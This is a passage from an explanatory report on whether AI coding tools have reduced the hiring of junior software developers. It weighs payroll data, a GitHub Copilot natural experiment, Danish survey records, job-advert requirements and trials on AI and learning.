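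A change in US tax law is one of the few other causes that would affect developers more than their colleagues. Until 2022, a company could deduct the full cost of developing software from its taxable income in the same year. It then had to spread the deduction for work done in the United States over five years, with only a tenth allowed in the first. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers' salaries would have made no profit but owed 21 per cent tax on $900,000, or $189,000. Crane and Soto's method couldn't remove this effect, because the rule applied to developers' pay but not to, say, the sales team's.

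The tax change poorly explains the difference between age groups. It applied to senior salaries as well as junior ones, yet employment of older developers grew. Companies short of cash might have stopped hiring without dismissing anyone, which would mostly have hurt young developers, but the gap in the payroll data kept widening in the year after Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also note that the tax rule can't explain the pattern outside technology.

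Offshoring is harder to rule out. If a company moves a junior post from Texas to India, US payroll data just show one fewer young developer. Junior tasks may also be the easiest to send abroad because they can be specified exactly, which also makes them easy to hand to an AI agent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that young workers also fell behind in AI-exposed jobs that are hard to do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist. That suggests offshoring isn't the main cause overall, but nearly all developers can work remotely, so it remains a possible cause for them.

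Remote work might also hurt juniors without sending any jobs abroad, because beginners are harder to train over video calls. Adjusting for how often each occupation's adverts offer remote work reduced the payroll estimate only from 18 points to 15. But economists Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using professional social media profiles and job adverts, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method as closely as possible to the payroll data and still found a link with AI, so the disagreement probably comes from the difference in data.

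A general shortage of openings may also be hurting young people. *Smells Like Teen Unemployment*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, describes a "low hire, low fire" market in which firms keep their staff but recruit few new people. The payroll data also show that hiring and separations have fallen at all ages since 2022. Weak hiring would hurt anyone looking for a first job, but it doesn't explain why young people in exposed occupations have done so much worse than young people in other jobs.

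### Evidence that points to AI

The payroll study's best evidence for an effect of AI comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to score each occupation on automation and on complementary use, in which AI helps people do their jobs. They then examined both scores and total use together.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the automation score. The relationship was much weaker at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero among the oldest workers. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young people's employment but was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. This is what we would expect if AI substitutes for beginners and complements experienced people. Interest rates, tax and a glut of graduates would not obviously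 produce the same pattern.

This is still a correlation, and offshoring could produce a similar pattern, because tasks that people can hand over to Claude are probably also easier to send to a contractor abroad. The conversations also come from one company's users, who may not be typical of the people in each occupation.

Geographic differences are also consistent with AI reducing employment. In the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce, employment of young people in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19 per cent. The fall was smallest in the states that use it least. By region, the decline was steepest in the West, at 21 per cent, compared with 7 per cent in the South. But again there is another possible explanation, because states with a lot of AI use may also have more technology companies that over-hired during the pandemic.

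AI has probably reduced the hiring of young developers since about 2024, on top of a slump that had other causes. The size of the effect is much less certain. Comparing firms that use AI with other firms avoids some of this uncertainty, because it doesn't require guessing which occupations are exposed to AI.

### Why adverts recovered but young developers' jobs did not

Job adverts for software developers have recovered since early 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that they rose almost 15 per cent between late February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, and June 2026, while adverts for all jobs fell 7 per cent. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 47 per cent of software adverts mentioned AI in April 2026.

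Even after rising 15 per cent, software adverts were still 27.5 per cent below their pre-pandemic level, while adverts overall were about the same as in February 2020. These figures imply that software adverts had fallen to about 63 per cent of their pre-pandemic level, so the rise made up only about a quarter of the shortfall.

Even so, the recovery counts against the view that AI is steadily reducing total demand for developers, because demand rose while agents became much more capable. Across all occupations, those most exposed to AI had the largest falls in job adverts between May 2022 and May 2026, but also the largest recoveries in the last year of that period. Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that AI may have made experienced developers more valuable. The occupations that had fallen furthest may also have had the most room to recover.

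Many reports say that the recovery has mostly helped senior engineers, because 71 per cent of the increase in software adverts between May 2025 and May 2026 was for senior roles. That figure is misleading on its own. According to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), 69.3 per cent of all software adverts were already for senior roles in the first quarter of 2026. Suppose there were 100 software adverts a year earlier and there are 114 now, in line with the 14 per cent annual rise that Fortune gives for April. The two percentages then imply roughly these numbers:

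| Software adverts | A year earlier | Now | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior roles | 69 | 79 | about 14% |
| All other roles | 31 | 35 | about 13% |

So senior and other adverts grew at almost the same rate, although this is approximate because the figures come from slightly different months. Juniors gained little because they started with a small share of the adverts. Senior roles make up a far larger share of adverts in software than in the whole economy, where they account for only about 14 per cent. The "other" adverts also include mid-level posts, so adverts for beginners could have fallen even though the group grew. Across all occupations, entry-level adverts were 6.3 per cent lower than in January 2025 and senior adverts were 13.5 per cent higher. The parallel decline that Iscenko and Curto Millet found up to August 2025 may therefore have ended, although their data cover different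 adverts.

Young developers' employment could keep falling even if junior hiring had recovered as much as adverts have. Adverts measure how many people firms are looking for now, but employment also depends on how many they hired over the past several years. In the earlier example, an occupation cut its hiring from 100 people a year to 80. If hiring then rose by 15 per cent, to 92, it would still be lower than the 100 people who turn 26 each year and leave the age group. The number of young workers would keep falling until everyone in the larger intakes from before 2022 had turned 26.

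Job adverts also don't always lead to hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI, by making adverts quicker to write, can lead employers to post more jobs that they are less serious about filling. Their payroll sample also excludes new companies, so start-ups could be hiring many young developers through adverts that Indeed counts, without those jobs appearing in the payroll study. However, recent research suggests that start-ups built around AI tend to be smaller and to employ more senior people.

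### Layoffs blamed on AI

Companies sometimes say they are cutting jobs because of AI. These statements are poor evidence that AI is the cause, since executives may prefer to tell investors the company is becoming more efficient than admit it hired too many people.

Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies planning large layoffs whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. The question is a checkbox on the notice they must file with the state, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology. The National Law Review reported that more than 160 companies had filed notices in a little over a year and that none had blamed AI or automation.

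This makes it unlikely that AI was openly driving large layoffs in New York during that period, but it doesn't prove that AI played no part. A company that promotes its use of AI to investors may not want to blame AI for job losses on a government form. It may also be hard to judge whether AI contributed. If a firm cuts 200 jobs to save money and expects AI to help the remaining staff cope, managers would differ on whether to tick the box. But in California, researchers using unemployment insurance claims found signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI, evidence that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe as suggestive.

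The larger problem is that layoff counts miss jobs lost through reduced hiring. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that dismissing staff costs money, damages morale and loses the knowledge that people need to use AI well. A firm can instead shrink by not replacing people who leave. If a tenth of its engineers leave each year and it hires nobody, it will have 27 per cent fewer after three years (1 − 0.9³). A company that cuts its summer graduate intake from 20 to five doesn't have to file a notice about the 15 it no longer hires.

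## What happens to hiring when a firm adopts an AI coding assistant?

Layoff notices miss a graduate intake that shrinks from 20 to five, but hiring records show it. If researchers also know which firms use AI, they can check whether those firms cut their intake more than others did. Raymond and Dillon did this for 5,414 large firms that together employ about 38 per cent of US programmers. They had GitHub's own records of which firms bought GitHub Copilot, and matched these to hiring data that the company Revelio Labs compiles mainly from LinkedIn profiles. Their results suggest that the assistant reduced the hiring of junior software engineers. (Microsoft, which owns GitHub, employs Dillon and has supported Raymond's research, so it has an interest in the subject.)

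### Why adopters are hard to compare with other firms

Firms that bought Copilot were already different from other firms before its business version went on sale in January 2023, so a simple comparison of the two groups' hiring can't isolate Copilot's effect.

| Before the launch | Firms that later adopted | Firms that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of staff | 10,754 | 4,218 |
| Growth in staff, 2021–22 | 10.5% | 5.4% |
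| New hires each month, as a share of staff | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Software engineers, as a share of staff | 6.9% | 3.7% |

Raymond and Dillon compared how adopters and other firms changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Relative to the other firms, adopters' technical hiring fell by about 10 per cent, but their technical headcount rose by about 7 per cent over the same period. Either figure can mislead on its own, since people could cite the first as evidence that AI destroys jobs and the second as evidence that it creates them.

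This can happen even if Copilot has no effect. In a made-up example, two firms start 2021 with 1,000 engineers each, and 100 engineers leave each firm every year. One expands during the pandemic boom and later buys Copilot, while the other stays the same size and never buys it.

| | Firm that expands, then buys Copilot | Firm that stays the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Hires a year, 2021–22 | 200 | 100 |
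| Hires a year, 2023–24 | 100 | 100 |
| Average year-end headcount, 2021–22 | 1,150 | 1,000 |
| Average year-end headcount, 2023–24 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

Difference-in-differences would give an effect of −100 hires a year and +50 engineers. Both numbers come from the end of the boom, when hiring drops back to normal but the people hired during the boom stay on the payroll. The method fails because the firms were not on parallel trends to begin with.

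### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

Raymond and Dillon used the dates of contract reviews, which made some firms adopt Copilot earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring.

All the firms in the study already paid for GitHub Enterprise, the business version of GitHub, which is not an AI tool. About once a year, each firm's buyers review the contract with GitHub's sales staff. Engineers at a large company usually can't install a new tool until lawyers, security staff and the purchasing department approve it. The contract review already brings these people together, so it is a convenient time to buy Copilot.

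The study compares firms that have had their review with firms still waiting for theirs, using the review dates that were in GitHub's records in December 2022, the month before the launch. For example, one bank might have a review in February 2023 and a similar bank in November. Their dates depend on when each bank first signed up, years earlier, and not on how many engineers it wants in 2023. But for several months, the first bank is more likely to have Copilot.

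Firms with early and late reviews looked similar in their hiring rates, recent growth and share of junior staff, but those with early reviews were larger because GitHub's sales staff had once pursued the biggest accounts at the start of each year. The size difference would matter if hiring at large and small firms moved differently after 2022, but allowing for separate trends by size and industry barely changed the results. Firms also didn't seem to buy Copilot in anticipation of a review. Among those that didn't have it yet, about 4 per cent bought it in each of the months before their review, and the share rose sharply only in the month of the review.

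### From the effect of a review to the effect of adopting

A year after their review, firms were about 21 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for one. Their technical hiring was about 7 per cent lower, or 51 hires a quarter instead of 55 for the average firm. "Technical" covers eight kinds of job, including software engineers, testers and cybersecurity engineers.

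The 7 per cent understates the effect of adopting, because most reviews didn't change whether the firm had Copilot. Some firms had bought it already and others still didn't want it. As with the bootcamp places in Buenos Aires and Bogotá, dividing the effect on hiring by the effect on adoption gives the effect of adopting, provided that reviews affected hiring only by prompting firms to adopt. In natural logarithms, which the study uses, the calculation is

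−0.073 ÷ 0.215 ≈ −0.34, and e^(−0.34) ≈ 0.71.

Adoption reduced technical hiring by 29 per cent, from 55 hires a quarter to 39. This estimate applies only to firms that adopted because their review came up. Firms that bought Copilot as soon as they could may have responded differently.

The estimate is also very uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 61 per cent to a rise of 9 per cent, which narrowly includes no effect. The effect of the review itself is somewhat more certain. In monthly data, technical hiring was 7.6 per cent lower after twelve months, a statistically significant fall.

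Firms did not appear to push people out. Separations changed little, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 12 per cent after a review. Total technical headcount didn't change detectably either. The average firm has 823 technical workers and hires about 18 a month, so a 7.6 per cent cut in hiring means only about 16 fewer hires over the year, or 2 per cent of the technical staff. A study of headcount alone could easily miss this change, which matters a great deal to people applying for jobs.

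Firms also advertised about 14 per cent fewer technical jobs after a review, though this result is only borderline significant. The adverts did not stay up detectably longer, which suggests that firms wanted fewer people, not that they were struggling to find candidates with AI skills.

### Which hires disappeared?

Raymond and Dillon count interns, trainees and early-career staff as junior and everyone above them as experienced, using a score that Revelio bases on job title, work history and age. They also had an AI model read job descriptions and estimate how much of each role was coding. The estimates ranged from 47 per cent for software engineers to 5 per cent for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware.

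Hiring fell for juniors in roles with a lot of coding. The estimates for junior hiring were negative in the four roles with the most coding and positive in the other four, while experienced hiring showed no such pattern. This pattern is the study's most convincing result, because chance would rarely produce one so strong and it is what we would expect if Copilot were doing work that juniors used to do. Overall, hiring did not fall significantly more in roles with more coding, or significantly more for juniors than for experienced staff.

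Adopting Copilot is estimated to reduce a firm's hiring of junior software engineers by about 40 per cent. The interval runs from a fall of 72 per cent to a rise of 1 per cent, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. The study found no clear change in the hiring of experienced software engineers, but that estimate is even less precise and is consistent with a fall of up to 56 per cent.

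A simple formula helps to explain the gap between the two groups:

engineers needed = total software work × the group's share of it ÷ work done per engineer.

If Copilot makes software cheaper and a firm decides to build more of it, total work rises for both juniors and experienced engineers. A gap between them has to come from one of two other changes. Juniors may save more time on their tasks, so that the firm needs fewer of them, or experienced engineers may take over tasks that used to go to juniors. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. In interviews in South Korea, senior engineers described keeping such work for themselves, which fits the second explanation. Raymond and Dillon add that coding is easier to separate from the rest of a junior's job. A junior might get one well-specified function to write, whereas a senior engineer's coding also involves making design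 decisions and taking responsibility for the result.

Firms also became choosier about experienced engineers. In the third and fourth quarters after a review, newly hired experienced software engineers were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate, and had finished their first degree about 1.3 years earlier. Both estimates are less reliable than they look, because the profiles often leave out degrees or dates. Firms also hired about 13 per cent fewer experienced engineers from outside, with no clear change in the number of posts filled internally. That 13 per cent is the effect of reaching a review, so it isn't comparable with the 40 per cent for juniors, which is the effect of adopting. Experienced engineers may therefore also have found it harder to move to a new employer, even if the total number of experienced posts did not fall.

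Offshoring was a rival explanation for the fall in young developers' employment. If Copilot made it easier to work with engineers abroad, firms might have moved junior jobs to India, where many already had staff. Raymond and Dillon found no sign of this. After a review, technical hiring in India fell by an estimated 6 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the firm's home country. But the interval for India runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a third, so the test could have missed a large shift.

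### Could the reviews have affected hiring in some other way?

The method is unreliable if contract reviews coincide with something else that reduces hiring. For example, firms might set their hiring budgets at about the same time. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis as if each review had happened a year earlier, before Copilot was on sale, and found no significant effect on hiring.

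This placebo test is weaker than it sounds, because it could follow firms for only two quarters after the pretend date, and the real effect took longer than that to become clear. Technical hiring was about 3 per cent lower two quarters after the pretend reviews and about 5 per cent lower two quarters after the real ones. Neither figure is significantly different from zero.

The other checks are more reassuring. A general hiring freeze would have reduced hiring of accountants as well as engineers, but firms hired slightly more accountants after a review, if anything. A cut to the whole technology budget should have reduced hiring of cybersecurity and systems engineers, but that hiring didn't detectably fall. The fall also built up over several months, as expected if firms were gradually introducing a new tool. A budget decision made at the review would probably have shown up sooner. Some other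 change could still be responsible, but it would have to follow the review dates and affect mainly juniors who write code.

### How much of the hiring slump did Copilot cause?

Average technical hiring at these firms fell by 29 per cent between 2022 and 2024, from about 55 hires a quarter to 39. These are the actual averages for all firms, whatever the cause, and their closeness to the estimates without and with Copilot is a coincidence. Raymond and Dillon calculated how much of the 16-hire fall Copilot could explain under three assumptions.

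| Assumption | Hires lost to Copilot, per firm each quarter | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm experienced the average effect of a review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Copilot affected only the firms that a review prompted to adopt | 3 | 19% |
| Copilot affected all adopters as much as those firms | 8.1 | 51% |

Even on the last assumption, other causes explain about half the fall. Their share could be smaller, because firms that adopted without any prompting may have cut hiring by more. The original estimates are also very uncertain, so all three calculations are too. Simpler evidence also points to other causes for much of the slump. Technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, ten months before Copilot's business launch. At firms that never bought Copilot during the study, the average monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7 per cent in January 2022 to 1.8 per cent in December 2024. This agrees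 with the payroll evidence that a wider slump came before any large effect of AI.

### US firms that advertise for AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, studied many more firms but measured adoption less directly. They searched almost 200 million US job adverts for roles that involved bringing generative AI into the firm's work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had ever advertised such a role, as 10,433 of the 281,111 firms in the May 2026 version of the study had.

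Junior employment followed the same trend at adopting firms and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopting firms, and after six quarters it was about 9 per cent lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment kept growing as before. "Junior" means roughly the same here as in the Copilot study, but these figures cover all occupations. Within the adopting firms, junior employment fell most in the jobs most exposed to AI.

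The decline again came from hiring. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors a quarter, relative to other firms, and fewer of their existing juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger put the fall in hiring at about 80 per cent by dividing by the average for all firms, about five junior hires a quarter. Adopters are much larger and hired roughly 15 a quarter, so their fall was closer to 25 per cent.

Junior employment at the adopting firms began to fall in early 2023, but most of these firms didn't place their first AI advert until 2024 or later, which raises doubt about whether adoption caused the fall. The researchers suggest that managers saw ChatGPT and stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. This is possible, but the adopters were also concentrated in information and professional services, where the pandemic boom was ending.

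Hosseini and Lichtinger have two good replies. First, the result holds when they compare juniors with seniors and allow for separate trends in each industry. Second, junior employment starts to fall about two quarters after a firm's first AI advert, with no decline beforehand. They also found that adopters' junior employment had not reacted unusually strongly to surprise interest-rate changes before 2022, although the rises of 2022 and 2023 were much larger than any in that period.

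The main weakness is that each firm chose when to adopt. A new chief executive might plan both to appoint an AI specialist and to employ fewer juniors. The number of juniors would then fall after the firm advertised for the specialist, but not necessarily because of what the AI could do. The contract reviews avoid this problem because firms adopted earlier as a result of GitHub's calendar rather than their own plans.

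### Why do Danish records show so little effect?

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of jobs, hours and pay. The workers came from 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, teachers and office clerks.

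As in the United States, early-career employment in exposed occupations had fallen, but it had fallen no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI chatbots than at workplaces that didn't. If AI had caused the fall, we would expect it to be larger where employers encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference in total employment, hiring or separations, even where the employer also paid for a chatbot and trained people to use it. For workers who used chatbots, they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 2 per cent.

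These workplaces are also easier to compare than the US firms. Within an occupation, employer characteristics such as size, age and productivity explain only 1.3 per cent of the variation in which employers encouraged chatbots. Danish employment law is unlikely to explain the lack of effect, because hiring and dismissing people costs about as little there as in the United States.

A better explanation is that the two groups of workplaces didn't differ much in how they used AI. Where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, 41 per cent of workers had still used them at work. Encouragement alone raised daily use only from 7 per cent to 18 per cent. The time savings were also small and unlikely to make an employer reorganise its hiring. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated them at 3 per cent on average.

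The comparison would also miss any effect all firms shared. If every manager in Denmark read about AI and hired fewer graduates, whether or not their firm used chatbots, the two groups would still look the same. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this but think such spillovers are small, partly because exposed occupations kept a stable share of total hours and pay.

They also found that workers who used chatbots were more likely to have changed occupation since ChatGPT appeared, especially to IT support, and that those who moved tended to go into better-paid work. Chatbots may have helped them move, or people new to a job may have found chatbots especially useful.

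### Do the three studies conflict?

The studies measure different things, so their headline numbers can't be compared directly.

| | Raymond and Dillon | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Firms based in the Americas and Europe | United States | Denmark |
| Sign of adoption | Buying GitHub Copilot | Advertising for someone to introduce generative AI | Encouraging staff to use chatbots |
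| Jobs covered | Technical | All | 11 exposed occupations |
| Data end | June 2025 | March 2025 | December 2024 |
| Result for juniors | 40% fewer software engineers hired | 9% fewer employed | No difference |

The two results that show an effect are closer than they look, because one counts new hires and the other counts everyone employed. If a firm normally replaces a quarter of its juniors each year, hiring 40 per cent fewer than usual leaves it with 10 per cent fewer juniors after a year.

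The Danish result also conflicts less with the Copilot study than it first seems to. Neither found a change in total employment. Copilot's effect appeared only among juniors who write code, and a study of 11 occupations could easily miss that. If junior developers made up a tenth of the young people that Danish workplaces hired, hiring 40 per cent fewer of them would reduce the total by only 4 per cent. Humlum and Vestergaard also examined each occupation separately and found no effect for developers, but those estimates are less precise because the numbers are smaller. The tools also differed. A chatbot that a few people open every day is a smaller change than a code editor assistant that firms usually bought for most of their technical staff.

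The Copilot study has the best design for finding a cause, and the pattern it found across roles is hard to explain without AI. Coding assistants have therefore probably reduced the hiring of junior programmers at large firms. The Danish study is a good reason not to assume that every kind of AI has the same effect in every job.

### What the Copilot study can't tell us

The firms in the Copilot study are on average 47 years old and employ more than 8,000 people. A start-up might use the savings to build more software and hire more engineers, which is possible under the demand model. The study counts each firm equally. It follows hiring for about a year after a review, so it provides little evidence about the long run.

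The study also covers an older kind of tool. During most of the study, Copilot completed lines of code and answered questions in a chat window. The data end in June 2025, before Anthropic and Cursor began selling business versions of their coding agents. Agents that finish whole tasks could reduce junior hiring further or start to affect experienced engineers. The effect could also shrink, because some managers may have stopped hiring based on what they expected AI to do and might start again if it disappoints them.

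The results also don't measure how many programming jobs the whole economy has lost. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) notes that researchers haven't yet tracked where the affected juniors go, though anecdotes suggest that some join smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Suppose the large adopters hire 1,000 fewer juniors and smaller firms hire 600 more. The economy then loses 400 junior posts. But if the adopters also use AI to win customers from competitors, and those competitors then cut 300 junior posts, the total loss is 700.

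## Can newcomers still gain the experience that employers ask for?

Most programmers gain their early experience in junior jobs, so when firms hire fewer juniors, newcomers find it harder to qualify for later jobs. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, analysed nearly all US online adverts for software developers, using data from the company Lightcast. They counted adverts that required up to three years' experience as junior, and those that required four or more as senior. In the year after ChatGPT's release, junior adverts fell by 14 to 15 per cent relative to senior ones. Some of the remaining junior adverts still required two or three years' experience, which a new graduate doesn't have.

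### More experience for the same job title

A general slump in technical hiring doesn't fully explain the fall. Allowing for changes in senior adverts, junior developer adverts fell by 11 to 13 per cent relative to junior adverts in other computing and mathematical occupations. Mechanical engineering, which is less exposed to AI, showed no clear change. But the gap between junior and senior developer adverts opened almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, which is probably too early for AI to be the only cause.

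The main analysis also leaves out adverts that state no experience requirement. Their share rose from 30 to 35 per cent in the year to October 2023, so some employers may have stopped stating a requirement without losing interest in juniors. However, Westby and colleagues got similar results when they estimated the missing requirements from the rest of each advert.

The average experience required rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 years a year later, an increase of about four months. The rise could have come from employers posting more adverts with senior titles, or from their asking for more experience under the same titles. An invented example shows how Westby and colleagues separated these two explanations.

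| Job title | Share of adverts before | Share after | Years required before | Years required after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software Engineer | 80% | 75% | 4 | 4.5 |
| Lead Software Engineer | 20% | 25% | 9 | 9 |

The average in this example rises from 5 years to about 5.6. If only the requirements had changed, it would have risen by 0.4 years, to 5.4 (0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 9). If only the mix of titles had changed, it would have risen by 0.25 years, to 5.25. These two increases add up to slightly more than the total because both changed at once. In the real data, higher requirements under the same titles added about 0.35 years, and the change in the mix of titles added only 0.01.

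Westby and colleagues conclude that employers asked for more experience for similar jobs. But "Software Engineer" covers people at many levels, so the average requirement for that title also rises if employers post fewer junior adverts. Among adverts that stated a requirement, the junior share fell from about 29 to 22 per cent in the year to October 2023. If junior adverts asked for an average of 2 years and senior ones for 6.6 throughout, that shift alone would raise the overall average by about 0.3 years (0.07 × 4.6). Most of the increase could therefore come from the fall in the junior share, with little change in what each kind of job required.

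Some of the increase may also be temporary. Earlier research by Modestino and others found that employers raise their requirements when applicants are plentiful and lower them when applicants are scarce.

The remaining junior adverts did not shift towards AI skills. Westby and colleagues measured the junior share of adverts requesting each skill and compared it with the trend before ChatGPT. The share was somewhat higher than the trend predicted for problem solving and attention to detail, and much lower for machine learning. Communication exceeded its trend by the most, but only because the trend implied an unlikely fall to zero. Between October 2022 and October 2024, junior adverts requesting AI skills fell by 46 per cent, from 1,915 to 1,029, while senior ones fell by 9 per cent, so a course in machine learning does not guarantee a first job. (Westby and colleagues report the junior fall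 as 86 per cent because they divided by the later number.)

### Where do mid-level engineers stand?

Mid-level engineers, with say three to six years' experience, are hard to isolate in the data, so any view of their prospects is partly a guess. Westby and colleagues put someone with four years' experience in the same group as someone with twenty, and the Copilot study counted everyone above the early-career grades as experienced. Payroll data show modest falls in employment for developers just above 25, but they group people by age, and some of those developers are juniors who started late.

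Mid-level engineers may find it harder to change jobs. Someone with five and a half years' experience would have met the average requirement in late 2022 but not a year later. In the Copilot study, firms also hired fewer experienced engineers from outside, though departures hardly changed. Mid-level engineers who already have a job are therefore probably safer than those looking for one.

In the longer run, mid-level engineers' prospects could improve or worsen. Agents can increasingly turn a written feature request into working code, which is much of what these engineers do. But mid-level engineers also know their employer's systems and can judge an agent's work. If firms keep hiring few juniors, today's mid-level engineers will also have fewer rivals for senior posts in a few years.

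### Does AI help slow learning?

Newcomers who do find work will probably use AI, which might keep them from learning what they would once have learned on the job. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial with 52 developers. All used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, including a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI chat assistant that would write the complete answer if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

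According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen was a research fellow, the group with AI scored 50 per cent on average and the group without it scored 67 per cent. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program, yet their group learned more. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults, perhaps because people without AI had made more mistakes and had to fix them.

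Scores also varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find and fix faults | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
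| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored almost as well as those without AI. But the groups were tiny. People also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn from the start.

The trial is better evidence about experienced programmers learning a new tool than about beginners. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They also took the quiz right after the task, so the gap might shrink or grow over time. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people can use them while thinking less about what to ask.

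Experiments with students also suggest that AI improves the work they hand in more than what they learn. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI scored 89 per cent on a coding task, compared with 69 per cent for 26 students without it. On a memory quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 41 per cent and the other group 53 per cent. Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* compared 275 students who had ChatGPT, an AI tutor that gave only hints, or no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercises, but neither understood the concepts or the code better than the group without AI.

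*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) found no overall effect of AI on learning in two laboratory experiments on programming. Students who had AI solve their exercises covered more topics but understood each one less well, while those who asked for explanations understood more. AI also seemed to help students who already knew something about the subject and to harm those who knew little. If that holds at work, AI would widen the gap between juniors who arrive well prepared and those who don't. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, 2026) also found no consistent learning gain in programming education.

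### When AI tutoring helps

Some AI teaching has improved learning. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. Every student had an AI tutor that held back answers until they had made a real effort. For a random half of the students, the system also chose the difficulty of each practice problem, based on an estimate of what the student already knew from their conversations with the tutor and their code edits. The other half worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

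Among the 770 students analyzed, those given individually chosen problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The trial shows that one AI tutor can teach better than another, but because both groups had AI, it can't show that either tutor is better than ordinary teaching.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary teaching. University instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, such as tutors that answer a question with another question, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would start using them a term earlier. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on the method of analysis. The uncertainty is large, and the plausible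 range for the lower estimate runs from 0.02 to 0.51. The courses covered subjects such as statistics and machine learning, so the result is only indirect evidence about programming.

Even an ordinary chatbot can help if students spend the time it saves on learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI spent less of their time writing and more reading, and they did better on tests without AI that day and a week later. The gain faded for students who had AI write the essay. Shen and Tamkin, by contrast, told developers to finish as fast as possible, which is closer to the pressure of a job. So junior developers may learn less with AI at work than they would in a well-designed course.

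### How beginners' tasks move to seniors

Juniors can't learn from tasks they aren't given. Yu and Moon interviewed 14 people in South Korea, and most of the senior engineers among them said that AI let them do routine coding, debugging and documentation they would once have passed to a junior. One start-up founder had dismissed many junior engineers in late 2025 and saw "no impact whatsoever". He could think of nothing a junior did better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won (roughly $70).

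The same founder had learned to program as a part-time developer by doing this kind of work, writing code to order and testing whatever came back. Another senior engineer said that people become senior by learning how work should not be done, and that juniors no longer see enough bad examples. Each time a senior finished a small task with AI instead of explaining it to a junior, the junior lost a chance to practise, so training could decline without anyone at these firms deciding to stop it.

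Beginners' work has not changed everywhere. A senior engineer at a large company said that juniors there did much the same work as before, with AI as an extra. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes protect beginners' tasks, though one interview is very little evidence for this.

In interviews with Yu and Moon, students described a similar loss at university. One had tried to do his assignments alone, but his classmates got nearly perfect marks with ChatGPT and he felt he had to use it too. He got the same grade in two related courses, but thought he had learned far more in the one where he relied on it less. Employers may therefore learn less from a good grade than they used to about what a graduate can do alone.

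### Who pays to train the next seniors?

A firm that trains a junior pays for the training, but other firms can hire her once she is useful. In a made-up example, a junior costs her employer $90,000 in her first year, including the time seniors spend on her, and does small tasks worth $70,000, so training her costs the firm $20,000. From her second year, her work is worth $30,000 a year more than her pay, so the firm gets its money back eight months into that year.

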